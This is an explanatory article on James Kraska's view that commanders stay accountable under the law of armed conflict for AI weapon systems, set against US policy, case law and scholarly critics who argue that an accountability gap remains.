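# James Kraska on command accountability for AI weapon systems under the law of war

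## James Kraska, the Stockton Center and the accountability question

James Kraska, an American international lawyer, holds that weapons run by artificial intelligence (AI) create no gap in accountability under the law of war. In his view, the military commander who puts such a weapon to use must answer for whatever it does, as for anything else under that officer's command. Kraska chairs the Stockton Center for International Law at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, and made this case in a 2021 article, "Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict". Other scholars disagree, arguing that a weapon that picks its own targets can kill unlawfully in circumstances where no court could convict anyone. Part of the disagreement is over the word "accountability", which Kraska uses to mean a commander's duty to answer to superiors and many of his critics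 use to mean a criminal verdict.

### A Navy lawyer's career

Kraska worked on the law of unattended machines before he worked on the law of war. After earning his law degree in 1992, he spent a year at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, a marine research centre in Massachusetts, on a fellowship from the Navy's research office. According to his U.S. Naval War College profile, *James Kraska*, he studied the legal aspects of autonomous and expendable marine instruments there. These devices gather data at sea with nobody aboard. He published an article on the subject in 1995, another on "the uninhabited future of military operations" in 1998, and later several on crewless naval vessels.

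Meanwhile he had become a judge advocate, a uniformed lawyer who advises commanders and tries cases in military courts. His curriculum vitae, Harvard Law School's *James Kraska*, lists his postings. He litigated criminal trials at the Navy's legal office in Yokosuka, Japan, from 1993 to 1996, and was legal adviser to an expeditionary force of the Seventh Fleet in Okinawa from 1999 to 2001. Between 2001 and 2008 he worked at the Pentagon, in the office of the Navy's top lawyer, on the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations, and finally on the Joint Staff, where he directed the division for international negotiations. The negotiations he lists include talks with several states from 2002 to 2004 on agreements about the International Criminal Court. In these years Kraska saw accountability mostly from inside the chain of command, and he wrote the 2021 article from that perspective.

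Kraska moved to the Naval War College in 2008 as a military professor. In 2014, after a year at Duke University's marine laboratory, he became the Naval War College's Howard S. Levie Professor of the Law of Armed Conflict, a civilian post. He has been Charles H. Stockton Professor of International Maritime Law since 2018, and in late 2026 he still holds that chair and heads the Stockton Center. He has also taught the law of the sea at Harvard since 2017, and Harvard Law School's faculty page, *James C. Kraska*, lists him as a visiting professor for spring 2027. Kraska specializes in maritime law but also writes on AI weapons, and most of his books concern navigation, piracy and the Arctic.

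### What the Stockton Center does

The Stockton professorship is the oldest chair at the Naval War College. It is named after a naval officer who drafted a code of the law of naval warfare for the US Navy in 1900. The Center that developed around it is a department of about a dozen professors and other experts in international law. They teach officers the law of the sea, the law of armed conflict, the law of military operations, and the rules for airspace, outer space and cyberspace. Some of these officers will later decide whether to launch AI weapons.

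The Center also drafts legal doctrine, and in 2022 it revised the Commander's Handbook, the US sea services' manual on the law of naval operations. It publishes *International Law Studies*, which *James Kraska* (University of Reading) describes as the oldest journal of international law in the United States.

These publications are easy to confuse because the same people write them. The Handbook is official. The services issue it, and naval officers and their lawyers work from it. An article in *International Law Studies* is the opinion of whoever signed it, and the college attaches a notice to its scholars' material that it need not reflect the views of the college, the Navy or the Department of Defense. The *Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* (2023), which Kraska wrote with Raul "Pete" Pedrozo and others, looks like a government manual but is a statement of the law by scholars.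 "Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems" is also a personal view, even where it matches the Pentagon's position. It appeared in a journal of which Kraska has been general editor since 2012. This doesn't weaken its reasoning, but publication there is weaker evidence of outside approval than publication in a journal he did not run.

### The rules of attack

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law or the law of war, is the body of international rules on how belligerents may fight. It applies to both sides regardless of who started the war. Nearly every argument about autonomous weapons concerns three of its rules.

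Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a less destructive weapon, giving a warning, or calling off the attack when the facts change.

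All three rules depend on what the attacker knew, or should have found out, at the time. Civilian deaths do not by themselves prove a violation, since an honest and reasonable mistake about a target can kill civilians without anyone breaking the law. A violation is not always a war crime, because criminal guilt generally requires that a person intended the forbidden act or knew what would follow. Lawyers dispute whether recklessness is enough. These limits on liability existed long before AI, and any claim that autonomous weapons create a *new* gap has to be measured against them.

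### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. This definition closely follows Pentagon policy and depends on whether the weapon or a person selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may steer itself, and may even follow a moving ship, but it attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Pentagon places operator-supervised weapons between the two. They select and attack targets on their own while a person watches and can stop them.

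Weapons of this kind predate the present debate. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, cites the Israeli Harpy as an early example. From the early 1990s, this drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself. A recent example is the V2U, a Russian attack drone that reportedly uses AI to choose its targets where radio control fails. A weapon's category also depends on how it is used. The American firm Anduril builds the Altius drone to run a whole mission unaided, but its chief executive said in 2023 that a human operator still decides whether it strikes. The armed force that uses such a drone decides how much of its autonomy to switch on. This bears directly on Kraska's case because an officer always makes that choice.

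The same analysis describes a situation in which the officer's role is harder to determine. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover, and the drones search for them one by one. If the drones then hit something they should not have, Just Security considers it unclear whether, or how, command responsibility would apply to the commander, who approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists.

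People use the term "accountability gap" for cases like this one, in which an autonomous weapon does unlawful harm and no human can be held responsible for it. The machine cannot stand trial. The operator may only have pressed a button hours earlier, and the programmer may never have heard of the village. The state that fielded the weapon may still owe reparation under international law, but the claimed gap concerns individuals.

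### Two ways for a commander to answer

Command responsibility is a doctrine of international criminal law that makes a superior liable for the crimes of subordinates if the superior knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. In its best-known early case, a US military commission in 1945 sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities by troops in the Philippines, although the prosecution had no proof that he ordered them. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets out the elements for military commanders. The forces must have been under the accused's effective command or authority and control, and must have committed a crime as a result of the accused's failure to control them properly. The accused must have known of the crime, or should have known in the circumstances, and must have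 failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, repress it or refer it to the authorities.

This doctrine fits weapons badly because a weapon is not legally a subordinate and, having no intentions, cannot commit the crime the doctrine requires. A commander who deliberately sends a drone against civilians is directly guilty, just as they would be with any other weapon. Accountability is harder to assign when nobody intended the result.

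Kraska relies mainly on what he calls military accountability, the commander's duty to answer to superiors for everything under command. Political, institutional and legal sanctions enforce this duty, ranging up to a court-martial under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the US statute on military offences. The duty applies even when nobody has committed a crime. For example, a captain who is asleep when the ship runs aground may lose command without having committed an offence.

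In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recounts leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, and he authorised them to fire. It was the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Nothing in this account amounts to a war crime, so the doctrine of command responsibility did not apply, but Ramos at once told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

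It is unclear whether that habit would carry over to an autonomous weapon. Ramos had weighed the reports himself and given the order to shoot at a particular place, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon might choose only the area, the hours and the type of target. Ramos concludes that in close ground combat, machines should inform the decision to use lethal force but never make it. He allows that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered settings such as the open ocean, which is the setting Kraska knows best.

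### US policy on human judgment

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current disputes concern the version that took effect on 25 January 2023 (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the decision to use force. The Department of Defense's summary adds that anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The weapon must also have proved reliable under realistic conditions.

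The directive deliberately leaves "appropriate" undefined. The United States explained to the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and its surroundings. Other governments prefer different terms. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, reports that 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. British policy uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight".

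Even Americans who work with the directive describe it in incompatible ways. It defines and regulates weapons that need no operator after activation, yet in June 2026 a defense official told reporters that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and strategy, more accurately says that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and that the human judgment it calls for can come before launch, when a person authorises the use of force. Even so, Just Security infers from the directive that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and knows of no report to the contrary.

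The official position on responsibility is firmer. The same official placed responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool with "the human operator and the chain of command", which is close to Kraska's view. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the West Point military academy, extends it to those who design or approve the system. The difference matters if a weapon fails because of a flaw that no commander could have detected.

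The directive is also under revision. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to issue an update within 90 days and to review the policy every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this puts the directive on a fixed cycle for the first time. The update is to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". The memorandum also keeps commanders "responsible and accountable", but it does so in a paragraph on censorship, surveillance and civil liberties, so it is weak support for any view about unlawful attacks in war.

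Congress has also taken up the issue. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" into statute. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require the military to record the data and logic behind target selection, and to log failures and near misses. This may be the draft's most useful provision for accountability, because a superior who cannot reconstruct why a weapon fired has little to question the commander about. The House committee's version was less detailed and deferred more to the Pentagon.

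Written policy works only if it is followed. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October report by the congressional watchdog, which found that Pentagon AI projects, including some for target recognition, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is moving faster on autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026) obtained a Pentagon memo of 30 November, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that calls for a new four-star command for autonomous warfare to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

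## Kraska's argument that AI weapons leave no accountability gap

In *Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), Kraska begins by describing how AI helps an armed force combine readings from many kinds of sensor into one picture of the battlefield, identify and track targets, select among them, and attack each by the most suitable means. Officers call the sequence from detecting a target to striking it the "kill chain".

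Critics fear that once AI runs much of this chain, humans will no longer be held accountable for the result. The fear has persisted since 2021, and the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) raises it again as China and Russia put more resources into swarming drones.

### The argument in steps

Kraska replies that no gap opens, because the commander is "always directly and individually accountable" for the means and methods of warfare, that is, for the weapons and the ways of using them. The abstract of the article gives the reasoning in four steps:

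1. The commander is accountable for every weapon and tactic that the force uses in war.
2. AI weapons are no exception, so the commander answers for selecting, overseeing and employing them.
3. This military accountability is the foundation of military duty, and it includes the legal obligation to comply with the law of armed conflict.
4. Superior officers and civilian leaders enforce it, if necessary under the Uniform Code of Military Justice.

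If all four hold, some human is always accountable for what an AI weapon does, no matter how small a part that person played in the final choice of target.

American regulations support the first step. Jessica Pyle, a Navy lawyer, collected them in *The Culture of Command* (2019), a paper she wrote as a student at the Naval War College. She explains that under Navy Regulations a commanding officer's responsibility for the command is "absolute", and delegating a task does not lessen it. The Army likewise makes commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. Both rules are American, as is the military code that Kraska cites. A commander in another country's forces, or in an armed group, is subject to whatever discipline exists there, which may be very little.

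In the second step, Kraska assumes that an AI weapon is still legally a weapon. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, agrees and quotes the Pentagon's law of war manual, under which the rules on attacks bind persons and place no obligation on the weapon. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, have similarly affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines. This supports Kraska only in part, because the parties said that states *must* retain human responsibility, whereas Kraska says that commanders already bear it.

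The principle also has to apply to a particular commander. Deveraux (2026) finds a gap in Pentagon policy on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, and proposes rules on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. If nobody has settled which officer may approve a given weapon, over what area and for how long, several officers could each blame another after a bad strike. Kraska's principle would still oblige them to answer for it, but their superiors would have no clear standard to judge them by.

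### What "direct" accountability adds

The word "direct" distinguishes Kraska's argument from attempts to extend command responsibility for subordinates' crimes to machines. Spadaro explains why that doctrine does not fit. It requires a relationship between two people in which the superior has "effective control", meaning the material ability to prevent or repress crimes, or to refer them to the authorities. In the trial of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, whose conviction the appeals chamber later overturned, International Criminal Court judges listed signs of such control, including the power to promote, remove or discipline members of the force. An officer can switch off a drone or send it elsewhere, but cannot discipline it or hand it to a prosecutor.

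Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias nevertheless treated the weapon as a subordinate, arguing in 2020 that it need only carry out the physical part of the crime, such as striking civilians, for its commander to be liable. They compared the weapon to a soldier whom the law excuses, for instance for diminished mental capacity, but whose superior still had a duty to prevent the act. Spadaro rejects the comparison because such excuses are exceptional among humans, whereas a machine can never form a guilty mind.

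Treating the human operator as the subordinate does not solve the problem either. If the weapon's autonomy kept the operator from forming the necessary intent, the operator has committed no crime, so no superior has a subordinate's crime to answer for.

Kraska holds commanders accountable for their own decision to use the weapon. This accountability doesn't depend on that chain, so an inquiry can proceed without a guilty operator or machine. A superior can ask why the commander chose this weapon for this place, what the tests had shown, what limits the commander set and who was watching. Spadaro therefore treats Kraska's article as a different kind of proposal, about a broader accountability that reflects how armed forces work.

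The law of armed conflict also contains direct duties of this kind. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not joined, places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Spadaro points out that breaching this duty is not in itself an international crime, though it can make the state responsible. Kraska's argument is strongest here, because military discipline can still apply to a careless attack that an international court could not punish.

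Direct accountability has a limit, however, because the commander may have decided well. An officer who chose a tested weapon, set sensible limits and could not have known of a hidden fault still has to explain the deaths, but the explanation may be a complete defence. Pyle quotes the newspaper columnist Vermont Royster, who wrote in 1969 of the naval tradition that an accounting "can absolve as well as condemn". This will not satisfy anyone who takes "accountability" to mean that someone faces consequences for the harm, and criminal lawyers have further objections.

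Responsibility can also move up the chain of command. Pyle suggests that a commander might bear less responsibility, or share it, if a higher authority ordered the use of an autonomous system against the commander's advice. Kraska's argument allows for this, since it covers the structure of the force as well as the weapons and tactics, and the abstract ends by holding "senior military leaders" answerable for how they select, oversee and employ autonomous weapons.

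### The sanctions and what each requires

Kraska's argument depends on superiors being able to sanction a commander who gives an unsatisfactory account of their actions. The abstract groups the sanctions by type but does not discuss them individually. Pyle explains how the Navy uses most of them, and how much a superior has to prove varies greatly between them.

| Sanction | Who imposes it | What it requires |
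|---|---|---|
| Relief of command | A superior officer | Loss of confidence in the commander; no offence and no trial |
| Public censure | The service's leaders | A judgment that the commander fell short; no conviction |
| Non-judicial punishment | A superior officer, under article 15 of the Uniform Code | A minor offence; no trial |
| Conviction for dereliction of duty | A court-martial | A duty that the commander knew of or should have known of, and a wilful or negligent failure to perform it |
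| Conviction for negligent homicide | A court-martial | A death that the commander's own simple negligence caused |
| Conviction for an unlawful attack | A court-martial | Use of the weapon as a tool to commit the violation, with the guilty state of mind that the offence demands |

Relief of command is the easiest measure to use against a commander whose AI weapon has gone wrong. The superior need not establish why the software failed, only a loss of confidence in the commander. Relief is administrative but severe, since it can end a career.

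Dereliction of duty is the most natural criminal charge. Pyle imagines a captain who launches an autonomous system where fighters are mixed in with a fishing fleet, without understanding how likely it is to confuse the two. The captain had a duty to assess the situation, choose a suitable system and oversee it, whether a person or a machine distinguishes fighters from fishermen. Proving that the oversight was inadequate is difficult. Where no written standard exists, the Navy has often pointed to the bad outcome as proof, and Pyle reports that it has had little success in convicting captains this way for what their crews did. A machine that learns could make conviction even harder by behaving in ways the captain could not reasonably have foreseen.

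Negligent homicide looks easier to prove, because the military version requires only simple negligence, which civilian courts generally do not accept as enough for a homicide. In 1979, a military appeals court justified this lower standard by pointing to the many dangerous things that service members handle. But the courts have been cautious about blaming one person for another's negligence. In *United States v. Flaherty* (1953), a court also convicted the senior passenger after negligent driving killed six soldiers. An Army review board overturned his conviction, holding that a superior must actually know that the subordinate is acting with criminal negligence. Pyle finds the same requirement in the unsuccessful prosecution of the company commander at My Lai, the Vietnamese village where American troops massacred civilians in 1968.

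Nobody has settled how that rule would work for a machine. A drone can't be negligent, so a court would have to ask what the commander knew about its faults. The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* also says that criminal liability depends on what was reasonably foreseeable, and that this is unclear for commanders who use AI weapons. When the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, proposed principles for military AI, it spoke of holding commanders responsible for voluntary, intentional and *informed* actions. An officer whom the manufacturer or the testers never told about a fault has a good argument that the decision to use the weapon was not informed.

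Records could make this knowledge easier to establish. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a Pentagon institute for security studies in Honolulu, argues that AI systems can log the information they considered and the options they rejected, far more objectively than people recall their own decisions under stress. Such a log would give superiors evidence for or against a commander, but it helps only if the armed forces require it and someone outside the commander's staff can read it.

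### The Fitzgerald collision

Pyle's main example is a captain who faced these sanctions although he did not make the fatal decision. Early on 17 June 2017, the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* was crossing shipping lanes near Japan and approaching three other vessels. The international collision rules required it to keep clear of all three. The captain and the second-in-command had gone to bed, leaving two junior officers in charge of the bridge. These officers discussed the traffic and decided not to change course for one of the ships, the *ACX Crystal*, partly because they had misidentified it. They recognised the danger about a minute before the collision, which killed seven sailors.

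The Navy's investigation blamed the officer of the deck, who had charge of the watch, for failing to manoeuvre, sound the danger signal or radio the other ship. That officer had also broken the rule to call the captain, who therefore had no chance to step in. The Navy nevertheless relieved the captain of command and charged him with offences including negligent homicide and dereliction of duty. The dereliction charge alleged that he had failed to oversee the watch adequately or to approve an adequate watchbill, the list of who stands watch and when. According to Pyle, the Navy charged him partly because he had not built a culture on board that could have prevented the collision. The Navy also relieved commanders at three higher levels.

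It later dismissed all the charges against the captain for reasons unrelated to their substance, so the case doesn't show whether a court would have convicted him. But the administrative sanction worked without a conviction and extended well beyond the ship. Pyle also sees value in the prosecution itself, because the Navy had to argue in public preliminary hearings about what it expects of a captain.

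### The same collision with a machine on watch

Pyle then changes one detail by having the captain switch on an automated navigation system, as regulations allow, before leaving the bridge. The system is meant to apply the collision rules, but it misidentifies the *Crystal* and holds its course, and the ships collide as before. In a similar scenario at the start of the paper, set in 2026, a captain stands trial after a machine misread another ship and did not alert her.

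Superiors could still relieve the captain, because they can lose confidence in an officer who left a machine in charge of the ship in a busy shipping lane at night, just as they can in one who left the wrong lieutenant in charge. For dereliction, the prosecution would ask whether the captain understood the system's limits, whether the traffic that night was within them, and whether anyone was checking, instead of asking about the watchbill. For negligent homicide, it would have to show that the captain's own choices were negligent, since no officer of the deck had been careless.

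Pyle considers an objection to treating the two captains alike. A captain is responsible for sailors partly because the captain trains them, sets the tone on board and decides whom to trust, but the captain may have almost no such influence over software. Pyle replies that humans are less predictable than software. The real officer of the deck disobeyed an order, while a machine stays within its programmed limits. If the Navy holds a captain responsible for a person who defies the rules, it has no reason to be more lenient with a captain who relied on something more predictable.

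The reply works for a navigation system with fixed rules and a known error rate, but it is weaker for one that learns. Pyle holds that even a learning system cannot depart from certain programmed limits, but concedes elsewhere that its learning could produce results nobody could reasonably foresee. While a captain can question a nervous lieutenant before going to bed, he or she may have no comparable way to discover that the software confuses one type of ship with another. The relief of the three higher commanders may be the better precedent, because officers above the captain are more likely to have chosen the system and accepted its test results.

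A collision is also an easier case than an attack, because the dead were the Navy's own sailors and the Navy could examine the ship and interview the crew. The outcome was different in Pyle's wartime examples, where the Navy court-martialled neither captain. In 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an aircraft attacked the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. The captain had not recognised the threat, and an automated defence that might have stopped the attack was not engaged. A year later the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, although the ship's automated systems had correctly registered the signs of a civilian flight. Superiors can always demand an answer, but they may decide to accept it, and no rule in Kraska's abstract obliges them to punish.

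Pyle argues that if society has weighed the risks of an autonomous system and fielded it anyway, the commander should not be liable for a predictable mistake within those risks. The judgment then falls on the policymakers who approved the system.

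## Where critics say a gap remains

Critics object that a commander may have to explain an unlawful strike to superiors, and may even lose the command, without anyone being guilty of a war crime or the victims receiving anything. Kraska published his article before most of these objections appeared, so his possible replies have to be inferred from his argument.

### War crimes without a guilty person

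In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof expects that autonomous weapon systems will inevitably commit serious violations of the law of armed conflict without any person having acted intentionally or recklessly. The abstract gives the examples of a weapon sinking a cruise ship, destroying a village or downing a passenger jet. Each would look like a war crime, but international law and most national systems define war crimes as wilful acts, so a prosecutor would have nobody to charge. Crootof thinks nobody *should* be criminally liable without a wilful act, and she looks for a remedy outside criminal law.

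The size of this gap depends on the mental state the law requires. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Antonio Coco, 2026) compares the standards. Under the Rome Statute's usual test of intent and knowledge, attackers who do not want to kill civilians can still be guilty if they know that civilian deaths will follow "in the ordinary course of events", which judges at the International Criminal Court have read as near certainty. Recklessness, a lower standard, means foreseeing a substantial and unjustified risk and going ahead. The Red Cross commentary on the First Additional Protocol and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia both accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians. Negligence, the failure to foresee what a careful person would have foreseen, is generally not enough for a war crime.

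Some misuses of AI leave no accountability gap under any of these standards. In one of Coco's scenarios, a cyber specialist corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it bombs hospitals and shelters. Coco thinks the specialist could be guilty as a direct perpetrator, much like someone who pulls a trigger. Accountability is harder to establish when a system acts unpredictably and prosecutors cannot trace the harm to anyone's wrongful act. Some scholars call this a "hard AI crime".

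Kraska could accept all of this, since military accountability does not depend on a conviction. He and Crootof disagree about whether it is enough for a commander to answer to superiors after a weapon has destroyed a village.

### Heller, Bo and honest mistakes

Kevin Jon Heller, another legal scholar, argued in 2023 that the same gap already exists for human soldiers. A soldier who attacks a vehicle that he genuinely believes is an enemy tank commits no war crime, even if the vehicle turns out to be civilian. The operator of a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and kills civilians also commits no war crime, provided the operator did not suspect the fault. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons are a concern only if they widen the gap. He expects them to narrow it, because machines should misidentify fewer targets than people, whose biases and emotions distort their judgment.

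Heller's support is useful to Kraska but awkward, because Heller admits that there is a gap, which Kraska denies, and considers it a normal feature of war.

Marta Bo replied to Heller in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025). She agrees that the gap already exists, but not that it is inevitable. She argues that it persists partly because the law aims at intended harm and partly because governments lack the will to pursue unintended harm. She also rejects Heller's comparison of humans with autonomous weapons, because armed forces mostly pair people with machines and a bad strike may combine the errors of both. She cites a report by *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an AI system the Israeli military used to nominate people as targets in Gaza. One source told the magazine that personnel would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising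 a bombing, just to make sure it was a man. When such a strike kills the wrong man, it makes little sense to ask whether a human or a machine made the mistake. Bo adds that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and that an accuracy rate from one set of test data may not hold on another battlefield.

These points undermine Heller's forecast more than his principle. If a gunner's honest mistake is no crime, it is hard to see why an officer's reasonable reliance on a well-tested machine should be one. Scale does make a difference, though, because a fault in a classifier can recur in every drone that carries it rather than ending with one shot.

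Bo also warns against solutions like Kraska's. In some aviation accidents, pilots were blamed even though control had largely moved to automated systems. Bo asks whether courts will similarly blame the wrong people by holding operators responsible for AI-enabled attacks, or treat the commander as ultimately responsible, which many people regard as a "panacea". Kraska could answer that a commander, unlike those pilots, decides whether to use the weapon at all and within what limits. That answer holds for an officer who can refuse, but it is weaker for a junior officer to whom headquarters has given one weapon and a deadline but no test data.

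Kraska has the stronger argument on a related problem. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on strikes that kill civilians while everyone involved blames someone else. The targeting specialist blames pressure from the commander, and the commander blames the intelligence. Such cases are hard to handle under criminal law because each person's share of the fault may be too small to prosecute. Military accountability requires the commander to answer for the strike regardless of who supplied the bad information.

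### Machines as subordinates

Coco shares Spadaro's doubt that command responsibility can cover a machine. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) disagree in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, using the case of weapons that consist of software. They argue that soldiers are subordinates because they work inside an organised system of command and control that limits their choices, and that software can occupy the same position. The commander gives it orders, monitors it, corrects it and can withdraw it, though by technical means.

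Whether this amounts to effective control depends on the weapon. Buchan and Tsagourias readily find effective control when a program may attack only specific targets on certain networks for a limited time, and the commander can abort the attack. Their harder example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant. The plant's network was not connected to the internet, so the worm's operators could not communicate with it after its release. They accept that command responsibility cannot arise if a weapon pursues a goal of its own outside the commander's framework. Their solution is therefore least reliable for the most autonomous weapons, which cause the most concern about a gap.

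Whether a gap remains also depends on how one reads the doctrine of command responsibility. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes commanders responsible *for* their subordinates' crimes. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer the Yugoslavia tribunal's approach in *Halilović*, which treated command responsibility as the commander's own failure to perform a duty. This is partly why they think the machine needs no guilty mind. Coco warns that such a shift could require significant legal development. It would also make command responsibility resemble a criminal version of Kraska's military accountability, since in both, commanders answer for their own conduct. Kraska does not need international courts to accept the shift, because American military law already punishes dereliction of duty.

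Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose adapting both command responsibility and accessory liability, which covers people who help others commit crimes. They write mainly about decision-support systems such as Lavender, which recommend targets for people to approve.

Scharf and Bazzy would apply command responsibility to an AI system by treating it as a "digital subordinate". The commander's duty to train subordinates would become a duty to ensure that the system is properly designed, tested and updated, and the duty to intervene would require some means of halting it. The people responsible for the system would be punished, with commanders liable under a negligence standard if they should have known of the violations. Scharf and Bazzy would also treat developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders. Buchan and Tsagourias reject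 most of this extension. They argue that command responsibility cannot cover manufacturers, developers or the officials who authorise a weapon, because these people have no effective control over it.

Scharf and Bazzy base their argument for accessory liability on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel whom the International Criminal Court convicted in 2014. Katanga had supplied weapons and support to fighters who attacked the village of Bogoro, knowing that they were likely to commit crimes. By analogy, they argue, a person who knowingly deploys a dangerously unreliable system would be an accessory to the acts of a "digital co-perpetrator". Scharf and Bazzy prefer this approach to strict liability, which would punish people for grave crimes without proof of fault. Their approach also needs no new treaty.

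The analogy to Katanga fails for unintended errors because Katanga helped people who meant to commit crimes, whereas software that mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle has no criminal purpose. Coco points out that the Rome Statute's rule on contributing to a group crime refers to a "group of persons", and that aiding and abetting requires an underlying crime. Accessory liability can still apply to people who help others misuse AI.

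Existing doctrine covers one of the cases Scharf and Bazzy discuss. In late 2023 the Israeli military used an AI audio tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. The military approved a strike despite internal warnings that killing him would mean destroying several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. Deciding whether those deaths were excessive means assessing a human judgment made on known facts. Kraska's principle applies to the officer who approved the strike just as it would if an informant had found Biari.

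### What a commander must know

Unpredictable software makes it hard to say what a commander should have known. Coco describes two positions. The first is that users should have an advanced understanding of how a system works and how it will behave in different settings. The second is that this standard is unreasonable and that only the effects a user could expect in the particular operation should count.

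Buchan and Tsagourias do not accept technical ignorance as an excuse. They expect commanders to take note of earlier errors and install available software that better distinguishes civilian networks, but they do not expect anyone to foresee every way a learning system may respond to a new environment. They add that a reasonable commander would not release a weapon where it is beyond control, unpredictable or untested.

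In *I Plead Ignorance* (2026), which appeared with Coco's article in volume 107 of *International Law Studies*, Jonathan Kwik identifies a perverse incentive. Kwik models how a user's state of mind changes after a first incident that harms civilians. If the user investigates and learns that the weapon has a dangerous fault, that knowledge could support a conviction after the next incident. Criminal law therefore gives the user a reason not to investigate, even though the duty to take precautions requires it.

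Military accountability has an advantage here because a superior can ask why nobody investigated, and a court-martial can convict an officer who negligently failed to investigate. But superiors may have the same incentive as the officer not to investigate, because if an inquiry finds a fault, they too will know about it the next time they approve the weapon.

In *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, Cho (2026) proposes a presumption that shifts the evidentiary burden to those with superior responsibility. This would weaken ignorance as a defense, so opaque software would no longer protect them. Kraska similarly demands that the commander give an account, but under Cho's proposal a conviction could follow. The proposal has to be compatible with article 67 of the Rome Statute, which protects the accused from any reversal of the burden of proof.

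Jenks and Roff would shift some liability to acquisition officials, who may have seen test results that no field commander receives. Kraska's argument already covers the senior military leaders who select AI weapons, but civilian officials are normally not subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice.

### What the victims receive

Military discipline serves the armed force. It does not give a bereaved family compensation or a right to hear the commander's explanation. Crootof therefore proposes "war torts", a form of state liability for serious violations of the law of armed conflict, modeled on torts, which are civil wrongs for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. Modern tort law grew out of the Industrial Revolution, and Crootof thinks autonomous weapons create a similar need. A state that benefits from effective but unpredictable weapons would be liable for the injuries they cause,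 even if no soldier is guilty of a crime.

States already owe reparation for violations by their armed forces, but the claim usually belongs to another state, which may not pursue it, and individual victims often have no court that will hear them. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) examines wrongful acts by states alongside war crimes by individuals. Crootof's proposal would create a separate regime for state liability to complement criminal law.

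Kraska could endorse war torts without changing his argument, because compensation from the state does not excuse the commander. War torts and discipline also complement each other, because a state using only one could pay compensation but leave a reckless officer in command, or dismiss the officer but leave the victim's family with nothing.

Laura Dickinson, a law professor, defends administrative accountability, which is closer to Kraska's position. An administrative inquiry can examine a chain of small errors without first finding one guilty person, and can recommend changes before anyone uses the weapon again. The drawback for outsiders is that the force usually investigates itself. Kraska's abstract includes no requirement that a superior publish the commander's explanation or the reasons for accepting it.

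### A worked example: the civilian vehicle

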